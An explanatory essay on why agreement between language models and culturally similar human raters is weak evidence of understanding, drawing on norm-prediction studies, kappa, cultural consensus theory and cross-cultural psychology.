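# When AI models and their human graders share a culture: what their agreement shows

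## What these tests measure and who grades them

Researchers often test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by comparing them with people. In some tests, the model predicts how people will judge a behavior. In others, people score advice or explanations that the model wrote. Both kinds of test measure agreement between the model and a group of human raters, and people often treat high agreement as evidence that the model understands how people think. But the raters tend to come from the same few countries as the people who wrote the model's training text. A model trained on American writing may agree with a rater who grew up in Ohio because both reflect the same assumptions.

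### One item, from survey to score

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each scenario pairs one of 37 behaviors (belching, flirting, praying audibly) with one of 15 situations (a bus, a church, an elevator).

First, in January 2023, 555 people in the United States rated the scenarios through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Each person rated 50 scenarios on a whole-number scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings, and their average served as the right answer.

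In 2025, the researchers instructed each model to imagine a number of people from the United States rating the same scenario on the same scale, and to reply with only an estimate of their average rating, to two decimals. They repeated the request five times and averaged the replies. The model's error on each item is the difference between that average and the average human rating. For example, if people gave laughing at a job interview a hypothetical average rating of 4.0 and the model's estimate was 4.6, the error would be 0.6 points.

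GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, rated drinking water at a job interview 7.85, while people's average rating was 5.39. It rated writing at a job interview 7.37, while people averaged 4.94. These were among its ten largest errors. Across all 555 scenarios, its average error was 0.68 points, and none of the 555 participants came closer to the group average.

The people and the model had slightly different tasks, since people gave their own opinion while the model estimated the average opinion. Someone who sees nothing wrong with laughing through an interview scores badly even if she knows that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues reply that the tasks overlap, because people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. The difference does not seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's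 everyday norms*, 320 people estimated the average, as the models did, and the models still clearly beat the typical person.

### Predicting people and being graded by them

The laughing item belongs to a prediction test, in which the researcher scores the model's estimate against existing survey answers. The survey respondents never see the model's output. In a grading test, someone might ask the model what to do after laughing nervously through an interview. The model writes a paragraph of advice, and raters score it for helpfulness or moral soundness, often alongside advice from a human. Sometimes another language model does the scoring instead.

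A researcher can adapt a prediction test to a different society by changing one word in the prompt, provided that somebody has surveyed that society. But grading requires people from the society itself, so a researcher who wants to know what Nigerians think of the advice has to show it to Nigerians. Raters who read a whole paragraph may also respond to its length, polish and confident tone, which a bare number doesn't have.

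Researchers usually interpret success at prediction as knowledge of social norms, and sometimes as more than that. Strimling and colleagues ask in their abstract whether models can reach "sophisticated norm understanding" from text alone, but caution in their methods section that extracting a collective signal from training data is different from human-like social understanding. Researchers tend to treat success on graded tests as evidence of competence, such as giving good advice, reasoning well about right and wrong, or answering safely.

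Neither result establishes how a model will behave. In a blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the 555-scenario study tested whether models know the norms, but left open whether they are inclined to follow them. The post quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the civil service examinations of imperial China, where candidates' essays on Confucian ethics revealed who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear. The comparison arguably fits grading tests even better than prediction tests, because in a grading test the examiner reads an essay.

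### Four measures of agreement

Correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, even if one set is higher overall. If people rate three scenarios 2, 5 and 8 and a model estimates 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's first two estimates are too high.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. In the same example, the misses are 2, 1 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 1 point.

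Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters pick the same label, so it suits labels better than numbers. If a person and a model each sort 100 replies into acceptable and unacceptable and match on 90, their agreement is 90%.

Chance-corrected agreement, usually measured with Cohen's kappa, discounts the matches expected by chance: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If a person and a model each call 90 of 100 replies acceptable and agree on 90% of the replies, chance agreement is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44.

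Which model does better can depend on the measure. Strimling and colleagues report R², the square of the correlation, which gives the share of the variation in people's ratings that the estimates account for. GPT-5 tracked the relative ratings of the scenarios slightly better than the older GPT-4.5, with an R² of 0.91 against 0.89. But its estimates were further from the actual ratings, with a mean absolute error of 0.81 points against 0.68.

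All four measures also need a right answer to compare with, and an average or a majority label supplies one even when people disagree. A mean of 4.5 can come from 40 people split evenly between 4 and 5, or between 0 and 9. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object to fixed human labels because they treat common sense as if it were the same for everyone. Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it only removes agreement due to luck. When two raters match because they grew up with the same rule, kappa counts the match in full.

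### How a model comes to share its raters' assumptions

A shared prior is an assumption that a model and its raters both bring to a test item because both got it from the same culture. A model can acquire one in pretraining, when developers repeatedly adjust it to better predict the next word in an enormous body of text. If most of the career columns, novels and forum posts in that text treat a job interview as a serious occasion, the model will tend to do the same when it continues new text about interviews, even if nobody has written that down as a rule.

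Much of the text comes from the web, and a good part of that comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. Common Crawl says developers have used its archive to build datasets including Google's C4, Hugging Face's FineWeb, and RefinedWeb, which was used to train the Falcon models. In a blog post, Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned toward English.

English's share of the web depends partly on whether one counts sites or pages. In W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, English accounted for 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026, with Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%; the English share had hardly changed in a year. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, counts pages and estimates that about 20% are in English, 19% in Chinese, 8% in Spanish and 4% in Hindi. Among the million most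 visited sites, though, its figure for Chinese drops below 3% while English stays near 22%. Some large languages are almost absent from web archives. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers but makes up roughly 0.013% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, according to a machine-compiled tally, Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*.

These figures are only a rough guide to what models learn from, because developers filter web text heavily, add books and code, and seldom publish the final mix. Language is also an imprecise proxy for culture, because a lot of English text comes from Lagos, Mumbai and Singapore.

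The assumptions also enter through human ratings. After pretraining, developers typically show people pairs of answers from the model, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. (Other models now do part of this rating.) If the raters find a certain joke harmless or a certain refusal rude, training moves the model toward their taste. Pretraining text at least contains descriptions of other ways of life, so a model can learn Japanese interview etiquette, labeled as Japanese, from an English guidebook. A preference rating usually has no such label, so the model is trained as if the chosen answer were simply better, even though the rating records only that these particular raters liked it more.

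Where the raters live is harder to determine than the language of the web. Prolific, which supplied the American ratings in the 555-scenario study, advertises more than 200,000 verified participants and offers census-matched samples for the United States and the United Kingdom. This suggests that its pool is largest in those countries, but it isn't a count by country. Prolific serves both AI teams and survey researchers, so the people who shape a model's answers and the people who later grade them could come from the same pool. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this happened for a particular model. In July 2026, Prolific told customers that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a competing marketplace, was closing to new customers, so Prolific's pool may matter more from now on. Some safety researchers deliberately recruit across many countries.

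Psychologists call the societies they have studied most WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The laughing item descends from research in that tradition. In 1974, Price and Bouffard's *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* introduced the grid of behaviors and situations, with 52 undergraduates as raters. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, by Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), is the widest survey of this kind so far. In it, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, including laughing in a job interview. The raters came from well beyond the West, but at least 55% were students and the average age was 27, so the pool still consisted largely of young people with a university education.

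In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) provide some evidence of how trained models answer by default. They had four models rate those 150 scenarios without naming any society. Three models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The default answers resembled each model's own picture of the United States, but when they were compared with the ratings people in the 90 societies actually gave, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest. The experiment cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of later human ratings.

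### Three claims that a high score might support

Here, "understanding" means a testable ability to predict people's judgments correctly, even when they differ from the usual answer of the training population, the people whose writing and ratings the model learned from. This definition leaves aside consciousness and lived experience. When a model correctly predicts that Americans frown on laughing at a job interview, the correct answer is also the usual one, so the item can't show whether the model has this ability. An item from a place where people hardly mind the laughter could show it.

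The most modest claim is that the model predicts this population. Strimling and colleagues tested that claim for the United States, and their evidence for it is strong.

The claim that the model also predicts other populations is a bigger one, and repeating the test abroad does not establish it by itself, because societies agree about a lot. People nearly everywhere consider laughing more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. A model that ignored the society's name and gave American answers for all 90 societies would probably still rank the scenarios reasonably well for most of them. Eriksson and colleagues therefore measured separately how far a model's estimates fall from the ratings within one society and how well it ranks the societies on a single scenario, such as by how much people mind laughter in an interview. The average correlation for the ranking was between 0.23 and 0.33,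 depending on the model.

The strongest claim is that the model represents why people judge as they do. Two societies could give laughing in an interview the same low rating, one because people find it vulgar and the other because they find it inconsiderate. In the human survey, Eriksson and colleagues asked some participants what someone who disapproves would see as the main problem. The models in the 90-society test were told to write only a number, so their estimates are at best indirect evidence of whether they represent these reasons.

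A model's errors can suggest that it doesn't know the reason behind a norm. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while Americans gave it an average rating of 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private distraction from the service. Someone who knows why reading in church is fine would expect a lower rating if the book were a thriller, and someone who knows why laughing in an interview is risky would expect the risk to disappear once the interviewer tells a joke.

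## Why agreement is weak evidence when the grader shares the model's assumptions

A test result supports a claim only if the result would be less likely if the claim were false. When a model trained mostly on American writing scores high with American raters, it may understand how people judge things, including people who judge differently, or it may be repeating the usual answer among the people whose writing it learned from. Both explanations predict a high score, so the score does little to show which is right.

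### Two explanations of a high score

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to understand or to repeat its training text. With raters from the home population, whose writing the model learned from, a model that understands has a 95% chance of scoring high, and a model that repeats has a 90% chance. By Bayes' theorem, a high score raises the probability that the model understands only from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

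Now suppose the raters come from a society whose judgments often differ from those at home. The model that understands has an 80% chance of scoring high, because its training data covers that society less, and the model that repeats has a 20% chance. A high score raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20), or 80%. The foreign test is harder for both models, but the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of their chances of scoring high, which is 4 abroad and 1.06 at home.

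Repeating the home test barely helps. Ten high scores in a row would bring the probability to 63%, but only if the tests were independent. A model that gives the American answer about laughing in an interview will probably also give the American answer about belching in one, so later tests add less evidence than the first.

A high score on the home test is still strong evidence that the model knows something about social norms. Suppose we add a third explanation, that the model knows almost nothing about them and has a 5% chance of scoring high. If all three explanations start at one in three, a high score cuts the third to under 3% and leaves the other two at 50% and 47%. People usually want to know which of those two is right, and the score barely helps with that.

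The foreign result depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance that a model that repeats American answers would score high abroad. If the two societies judge nearly everything alike, that chance might be 70%, and a high score would then raise the probability of understanding only to 53%. Raters from another country are informative only to the extent that their country's judgments differ from American ones.

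### How a common core hides ignorance of differences

We can illustrate how much the differences matter by treating each society's average rating of a scenario as the sum of two parts. The common part is the same everywhere and reflects, for example, that laughing suits a party better than a funeral. The local part is how far that society's rating differs from the common part. If the common part has a variance of 1 across scenarios, each local part has a variance of 0.15, and the local parts are uncorrelated with each other and with the common part, then each society's average ratings have a variance of 1.15.

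A predictor that knows only the common part correlates 1 ÷ √1.15, or 0.93, with the ratings of every society. A predictor that has copied the home culture perfectly correlates 1.00 at home. Abroad it has only the common part right, and its correlation is 1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.87. A larger local part changes the picture:

| Correlation with people's ratings | Local variance 0.15 | Local variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
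| Knows only the common part, any society | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Copies the home culture, tested at home | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copies the home culture, tested abroad | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The predictor behind the 0.93 contains no information about how societies differ. Yet a researcher who checked only how well it orders scenarios within each society would see 0.93 in country after country. This is why the weak correlations that Eriksson and colleagues found when models ranked the 90 societies matter so much.

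By the same arithmetic, though, the objection matters less when local variance is small. Testing the copier at home rather than abroad inflates its correlation by 0.13 when the local variance is 0.15, but would inflate it by only about 0.02 if the variance were 0.02. An all-American rater pool therefore does little harm where people nearly everywhere judge alike.

The example simplifies in two ways. Neighboring societies probably share some of their local departures, so the correlation for a model that copies American norms would fall less in Canada than in Japan. Correlation also doesn't measure overall strictness, so a society that rated every scenario two points lower than the United States would produce the same correlations as the United States.

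Psychologists ran into a version of this problem in the 1950s, when they scored people on how accurately they predicted other people's answers. Cronbach's *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* showed that such scores mix several abilities. One, stereotype accuracy, is knowing how people in general answer each question. Another, differential accuracy, is knowing how particular people depart from that pattern. Someone who knew only the typical answers could therefore seem good at judging individuals. Similarly, the predictor that scores 0.93 uses only the typical answer across societies, not how particular societies depart from it.

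### Why kappa leaves shared bias in place

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for agreement that comes from shared assumptions. As Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), its chance term uses only how often each rater applies each label overall and assumes that the two raters label independently. When raters share a culture, their labels aren't independent, and kappa counts the resulting extra matches as genuine agreement.

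Suppose a model and an American rater sort 100 jokes and give identical labels, 60 harmless and 40 offensive. Their kappa is a perfect 1, but it doesn't show whether raters elsewhere would agree. Suppose those raters give the same labels to 80 of the jokes but find the other 20 offensive, all of which the model and the American called harmless. The model's agreement with them is 80%, chance agreement is 48% (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), and kappa is 0.62.

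Artstein and Poesio warn that good agreement can't ensure validity, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education. Annotators can label student engagement very consistently, but an AI system built on their labels can still miss students who are engaged but quiet.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated training and testing a system on labels with the same bias. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then scored it on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the coders' mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels, since random mistakes contain no pattern to learn. When the coders overused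 one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against the coders could exceed its true accuracy. This happened even at kappa values between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers in the field commonly tolerate, and it could happen above 0.8 where the real pattern in the data was weak. In practice, researchers don't have the correct labels, so they would see only the inflated score.

Researchers dispute how well kappa corrects for chance agreement. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that six chance-corrected measures, including kappa, predicted true reliability worse than plain percent agreement did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a stricter baseline. It compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, so models don't count as similar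 merely because both are right on the same items. But calculating accuracy requires correct answers, and for social norms those answers usually come from a pool of raters and reflect whatever assumptions the raters share.

### When agreement does reveal knowledge

Anthropologists often question people without having an answer key. For example, they might ask townspeople which diseases are contagious to learn what the town believes. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory for such cases in *Culture as Consensus*. The theory uses the pattern of agreement among informants to estimate both the answers their culture considers correct and how well each informant knows them.

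The theory assumes that all informants share one answer key. It also assumes that each informant answers independently, so their answers resemble each other only because each resembles the key. Finally, it assumes that the questions are equally difficult, so an informant has the same competence on all of them. Competence, written D, is the probability that the informant knows the answer instead of guessing.

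On a question with L options, informants i and j match if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess the same option. Adding up these probabilities gives:

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) ÷ L

For example, two informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should match on 70% of true-false questions (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2). A researcher can also work backward from a 70% match rate to find that the two competences multiply to 0.4. The researcher can't tell from one product who knows more, but three informants form three pairs. If the products are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30, the competences must be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The researcher can then infer the answer key by giving more weight to the informants who know more.

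Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-false general-knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from matches alone correlated 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method recovered the correct answer to all but one question. That question stated that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. Most of the students wrongly thought this was true, so the method marked it as true.

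The theory also provides a way to check whether a group shares an answer key. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. A single underlying factor accounted for 69% of the variation in how closely their answers matched, and the next factor for 8%, as expected if they shared one key. When the same people sorted the diseases by whether each called for hot or cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared beliefs about which remedies to use.

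This is the best case for taking agreement seriously. The majority can be wrong on a question like the one about *Spartacus*. But if nearly all Americans consider laughing out of place in a job interview, then by American norms it is, and there is no further fact they could have missed. A model that matches American raters on such items knows the American answer key, though the first assumption limits this inference to people who share that key. The second assumption also fits a language model poorly, since the model may have learned from text that its fellow informants wrote. If that text often named Burton as the star of *Spartacus*, a model that repeated the mistake would appear more competent.

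Researchers have extended the method beyond a single answer key and true-false questions. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) uses a version that allows several consensus answers. The formal model doesn't apply to ratings on a scale, but *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method, describes an informal version with fewer assumptions.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied consensus analysis to ten language models and to people in ten countries, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In some domains, the models' competence scores were higher than the human average. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that these scores show the models' answers were closer to the majority's pattern, not that the models had better cultural knowledge. Answers in the exact middle of opinion score high, and real people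 seldom give them.

They also compared the consensus among models with the consensus among people. On religious values, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on every question, on average across five ethnically diverse countries, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. On attitudes to science and technology in the same countries, the models again agreed with each other more than people did, but their consensus answer matched the human one on only 36% of the questions.

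### How many raters a panel is worth

When raters share assumptions, adding more of them helps less than it seems to. Suppose n raters each give the right answer plus an error, every error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so the variance of the average error is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With m independent raters, it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

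m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 40 raters are worth about 8 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number rises toward 1 ÷ ρ, here 10, and adding raters can't raise it above that. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion for forecasts and other estimates with correlated errors. The formula assumes that every pair of raters is equally correlated, which is only roughly true of real panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checked it against a method without that assumption and got nearly the same result, about 2.2 effective votes from nine model judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 for a different panel of ten.

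How correlated human raters' errors are depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the 555-scenario study, about 40 Americans rated each scenario. If the goal is to estimate the average American rating, the views that Americans share are part of the right answer. The errors are then individual quirks, which are probably close to independent, so 40 raters provide about as much information as 40 independent raters would.

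If the goal is instead to measure the common part of human judgment, the American local part becomes an error that all 40 raters share. With the local variance of 0.15 from the earlier example and a variance of 1.35 for individual quirks, the correlation between two Americans' errors is 0.15 ÷ 1.5, or 0.1. The panel is then only as informative as about 8 raters with independent errors. Even an unlimited number of Americans would be no more informative than ten raters from ten different societies, assuming those societies' local parts are independent.

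### When varied evidence is stronger, and when it isn't

The advice to recruit more varied raters is an instance of the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, which says that, other things being equal, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly (Landes 2021). One explanation, from the philosopher Paul Horwich, is that varied evidence is better at ruling out rival hypotheses. This fits the foreign test, which is useful because a model that only repeats would struggle with it.

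The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) sets out their argument and a reply to it. In a simplified version of their model, a reliable source always reports the truth about a hypothesis. An unreliable source gives a positive report with the same fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. The question is whether two positive reports are stronger evidence when the sources' reliability is independent, or when the sources are either both reliable or both unreliable.

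Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, each source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from independent sources raise the probability of the hypothesis to 84%. If the sources are instead either both reliable or both unreliable, two positive reports raise it to 88%. Two unreliable sources would seldom both give positive reports, so two positive reports are evidence that both sources are reliable.

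Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science seldom answer at random. More often they are biased and lean the same way every time. Claveau imagines someone who wants to know whether long-lasting unemployment benefits raise French unemployment, but who calculates the correlation between the prices of two kinds of fish at a Rotterdam market. Running the calculation again gives the same number and no new information. When biased sources share the same reliability, a second positive report adds nothing, so the probability in the example above stays at 69%.

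Raters with a shared prior are much more like Claveau's biased sources than like Bovens and Hartmann's coin tossers. Asking a hundred more Americans will confirm only that laughing in an interview looks bad to Americans. Bovens and Hartmann's case does apply when the worry is that some online raters click at random to finish quickly. Matching answers from similar people are good evidence that they read the questions. A uniform pool has an advantage here, because when raters from different cultures disagree, a researcher can't easily tell carelessness from a real difference in norms.

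Independence also comes in degrees, and philosophers still disagree about partial independence. Claveau found that a little more independence can sometimes weaken confirmation, but only when each source has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that these exceptions disappear with a better one. Elsewhere, Claveau and a coauthor found exceptions however likely the sources are to be unreliable, and they call the thesis that more varied evidence confirms more strongly a rule of thumb at best. A rule of thumb is probably enough for choosing raters, provided the extra variety helps distinguish between the explanations at issue. Adding Americans from ten more states makes a pool more varied, but it may do little to distinguish a model that understands other societies from one that repeats American answers.

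### Is sharing the assumptions the skill itself?

A defender of these tests can reply that the tests are measuring the ability to share people's assumptions. Someone who grew up in Ohio knows how Ohioans judge a job interview because she absorbed their culture, and nobody calls her knowledge fake. The defender would say a model shouldn't be held to a higher standard.

Research on human prediction gives this reply some support, because people who project their own views onto others often predict better than those who don't. *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) examined the standard assumption that people predict others' attitudes less accurately because they rely too much on their own. Projection often helps because most people hold popular views more often than unpopular ones. If 70% of a town favors a proposal and each resident guesses that the majority agrees with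 her, 70% of the guesses will be right, compared with half for a coin toss.

The reply succeeds for the claim that a model predicts its home population. Understanding and repetition both produce good predictions in that case, so a user who wants to know how Americans will react doesn't need to know which one the model relies on. But the claim covers only the population at the time of the test, and norms change. A model that predicts the average American reaction well may also still predict poorly for Americans who are far from the average.

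The reply is only partly right about other populations. In the variance example, a perfect copy of the home culture's judgments still correlates 0.87 with foreign ratings because it includes the common part of human judgment. But it matches foreign differences only by accident, and its own local part lowers the correlation. A predictor of the common part alone would do better abroad, at 0.93. The projecting residents have the same problem. If they move to a town where only 30% favor the proposal and keep guessing that the majority agrees with them, only 30% of their guesses will be right.

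The reply gives the least support to the claim that a model represents why people judge as they do. The assumptions a model shares with its raters could include their reasons, since people often explain themselves in the text that models learn from, but agreement on the rating doesn't show that they do. The Ohioan may not know the reasons either, and that doesn't make her predictions less accurate. Researchers may be able to test for the reasons without foreign raters, by changing details of the case and checking whether the model's estimates change in the same way as the home raters' judgments. If people dislike eating on a bus because of the smell, a plain cracker should bother them less than a curry. If they think meals should be private, the two should bother them about equally.

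## How much judgments differ between countries, and whose answers models resemble

The objection to home raters holds only if people in other countries judge differently from Americans and models lean toward the American answers. Psychologists were debating how much people differ long before anyone tested a chatbot.

### The WEIRD critique and Many Labs 2

In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had based claims about all of humanity on people from a few unusual societies, which they called WEIRD. They also argued that WEIRD people are often outliers, so a finding about them can be a poor guide to everyone else. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues including Henrich, lists some of the differences. People in WEIRD societies tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers, less respectful of authority and less loyal to their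 local group. Even the perception of visual illusions varies between populations.

*Many Labs 2*, a large replication project from 2018, seemed to show that differences between countries seldom matter much. The researchers repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, running each study in about half of the samples. Fifteen findings held up, though the median effect shrank from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15. The estimated variation in an effect from sample to sample exceeded 0.2 standard deviations for only one of the 28 effects, and was around 0.1 for eight others. The effects also differed little between more and less WEIRD countries.

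*Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), by Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, argues that the project was a weak test of culture. About 39% of the participants were in the United States, and the researchers recruited everyone through universities or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan co-wrote the paper and have a stake in the answer, but these numbers are hard to dismiss. Testing a model on Americans alone would do little harm if culture mattered as little as the project's results suggest.

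Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also calculated how culturally distant the participants were from Americans. They applied a measure from population genetics to answers to the World Values Survey. It is roughly the share of the variation in two countries' answers that comes from differences between the countries rather than within them. The participants' average distance from the United States, with Americans included, was 0.062. Germany's distance is 0.069, and the most distant countries reach about 0.3.

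They then simulated studies like those in Many Labs 2, with an effect of 0.35 standard deviations in the United States that fell to zero in the most distant countries. The project's comparison of more and less WEIRD countries detected the difference only 28% of the time. When the effect fell by half instead, the comparison detected the difference 4% of the time. Nearly half of the 28 findings also failed to replicate, and an effect that is zero everywhere can't vary between countries.

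However, when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalyzed the real Many Labs 2 data with their better measure of distance, the project's conclusions hardly changed. They have shown that the project would probably have missed an effect of culture, but not that culture affected these findings.

Many Labs 2 also reports many of its findings as effects, such as how far a change in wording shifts people's answers, while most model tests need the ratings themselves. Suppose a new wording raises approval from 6 to 7 in one country and from 2 to 3 in another. The effect is one point in both, so a study of effects would find no cultural difference. But a model that guessed 6 for the original wording in both countries would be four points off in the second. The project's findings are therefore more relevant to whether models can predict experimental effects than to whether they can predict ratings.

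A company that recruits raters through universities and online work platforms could hire in 36 countries and still end up with people who are culturally close to Americans.

### Which moral judgments travel

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) used an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, but only 130 countries had 100 or more responses, according to MIT News.

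Players strongly preferred to spare humans over other animals, many people over few, and the young over the old, according to Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed*. Awad said there that people everywhere agreed on these main preferences to some degree, but their strength varied. The countries fell into three clusters, and players in the eastern cluster, which includes many Asian countries, favored the young less.

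The players had internet access and chose to take part, so they may resemble one another more than their compatriots do. There is some evidence that the preference for saving more lives extends beyond this group. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that members of a horticultural population in Nicaragua also largely accepted sacrificing one person to save several.

How much people accept excuses seems to vary more. For *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016), researchers read the same stories to people in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and pastoralists, and in two Western ones. In one story, a man puts insecticide in the local water supply, either knowing that it's poison or believing that it's safe. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused the man who believed it was safe. People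 in most of the other societies didn't, and in some they judged him nearly or exactly as harshly as the deliberate poisoner.

A model that excused the mistaken man would match American raters whether or not it knew that people elsewhere would blame him.

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue against reading too much into the 2016 study's result. They reject the idea that some societies ignore what a wrongdoer was thinking. Every society in that study accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defense. The differences between societies also depended heavily on the story. Societies varied about twice as much in how harshly they judged theft compared with, for example, eating a forbidden food as they did in how much weight they gave to intentions overall.

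Barrett and Saxe also describe communities in Madagascar where people believe that incest brings failed crops and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related. The same people distinguish carefully between killing a neighbor's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. A model that had learned "people in Madagascar disregard intentions" would wrongly predict that they judge both killings the same way.

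Other patterns appear across quite different societies. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* covers five small-scale societies and two large ones, and reports that people generally condemned a wrong less if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it.

In large surveys, how much countries' answers differ depends on the topic. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) includes figures for people in 11 countries, from Brazil to Iran to the Netherlands. The researchers measured the differences with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the countries' average answers divided by their mean. It was only 0.07 for the importance of family and for whether science and technology make life better, but 0.49 for whether casual sex is justifiable and 0.50 for whether prostitution is. The researchers chose their ethical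 questions partly because countries disagree about them, so these figures overstate how much moral judgments differ in general.

People in different countries often agree on which of two outcomes is worse, but they disagree more about how much worse it is, which excuses count, and what is acceptable in sex and family life.

### What "Which Humans?" correlated

Atari and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that models' answers lean toward those of people in WEIRD societies. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. After cleaning, the data had 262 variables.

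Each country's resemblance score was the correlation between its people's average answers and the model's across all the variables. In the 49 countries with data on cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between that distance and the resemblance score was −.70, so the model's answers resembled a country's answers less the further that country was culturally from the United States. Distance accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance (.70² = .49).

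The correlation of −.70 shows that resemblance fell with distance, but all 49 resemblance scores could still be positive. It therefore doesn't show that the model disagreed with people in distant countries. It also doesn't show that culture was the cause, since resemblance correlated more strongly, at .85, with both national income per person and the United Nations' index of human development. Its correlation with the share of people online was .69. The argument about shared assumptions doesn't depend on which of these explains the pattern. It requires only that the people who wrote the training text and the people who grade the model come from similar places, whether because those places are Western or because they are rich and online.

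The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, but they weren't typically Western either. On two of the 20 main dimensions of the data, they were outliers compared with all the human populations.

The lean also appeared in a task unrelated to values. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. The model's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

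The model is now several generations old, and later work suggests that the lean differs between models. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, put World Values Survey questions to five models and found that GPT-3.5 aligned most closely with WEIRD countries and BLOOM, a model designed to be multilingual, least closely. They scored each letter of WEIRD separately, using measures such as years of schooling and national income. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues object to this practice in general, because the inventors of the acronym meant it as a reminder that people differ, not as a theory of why.

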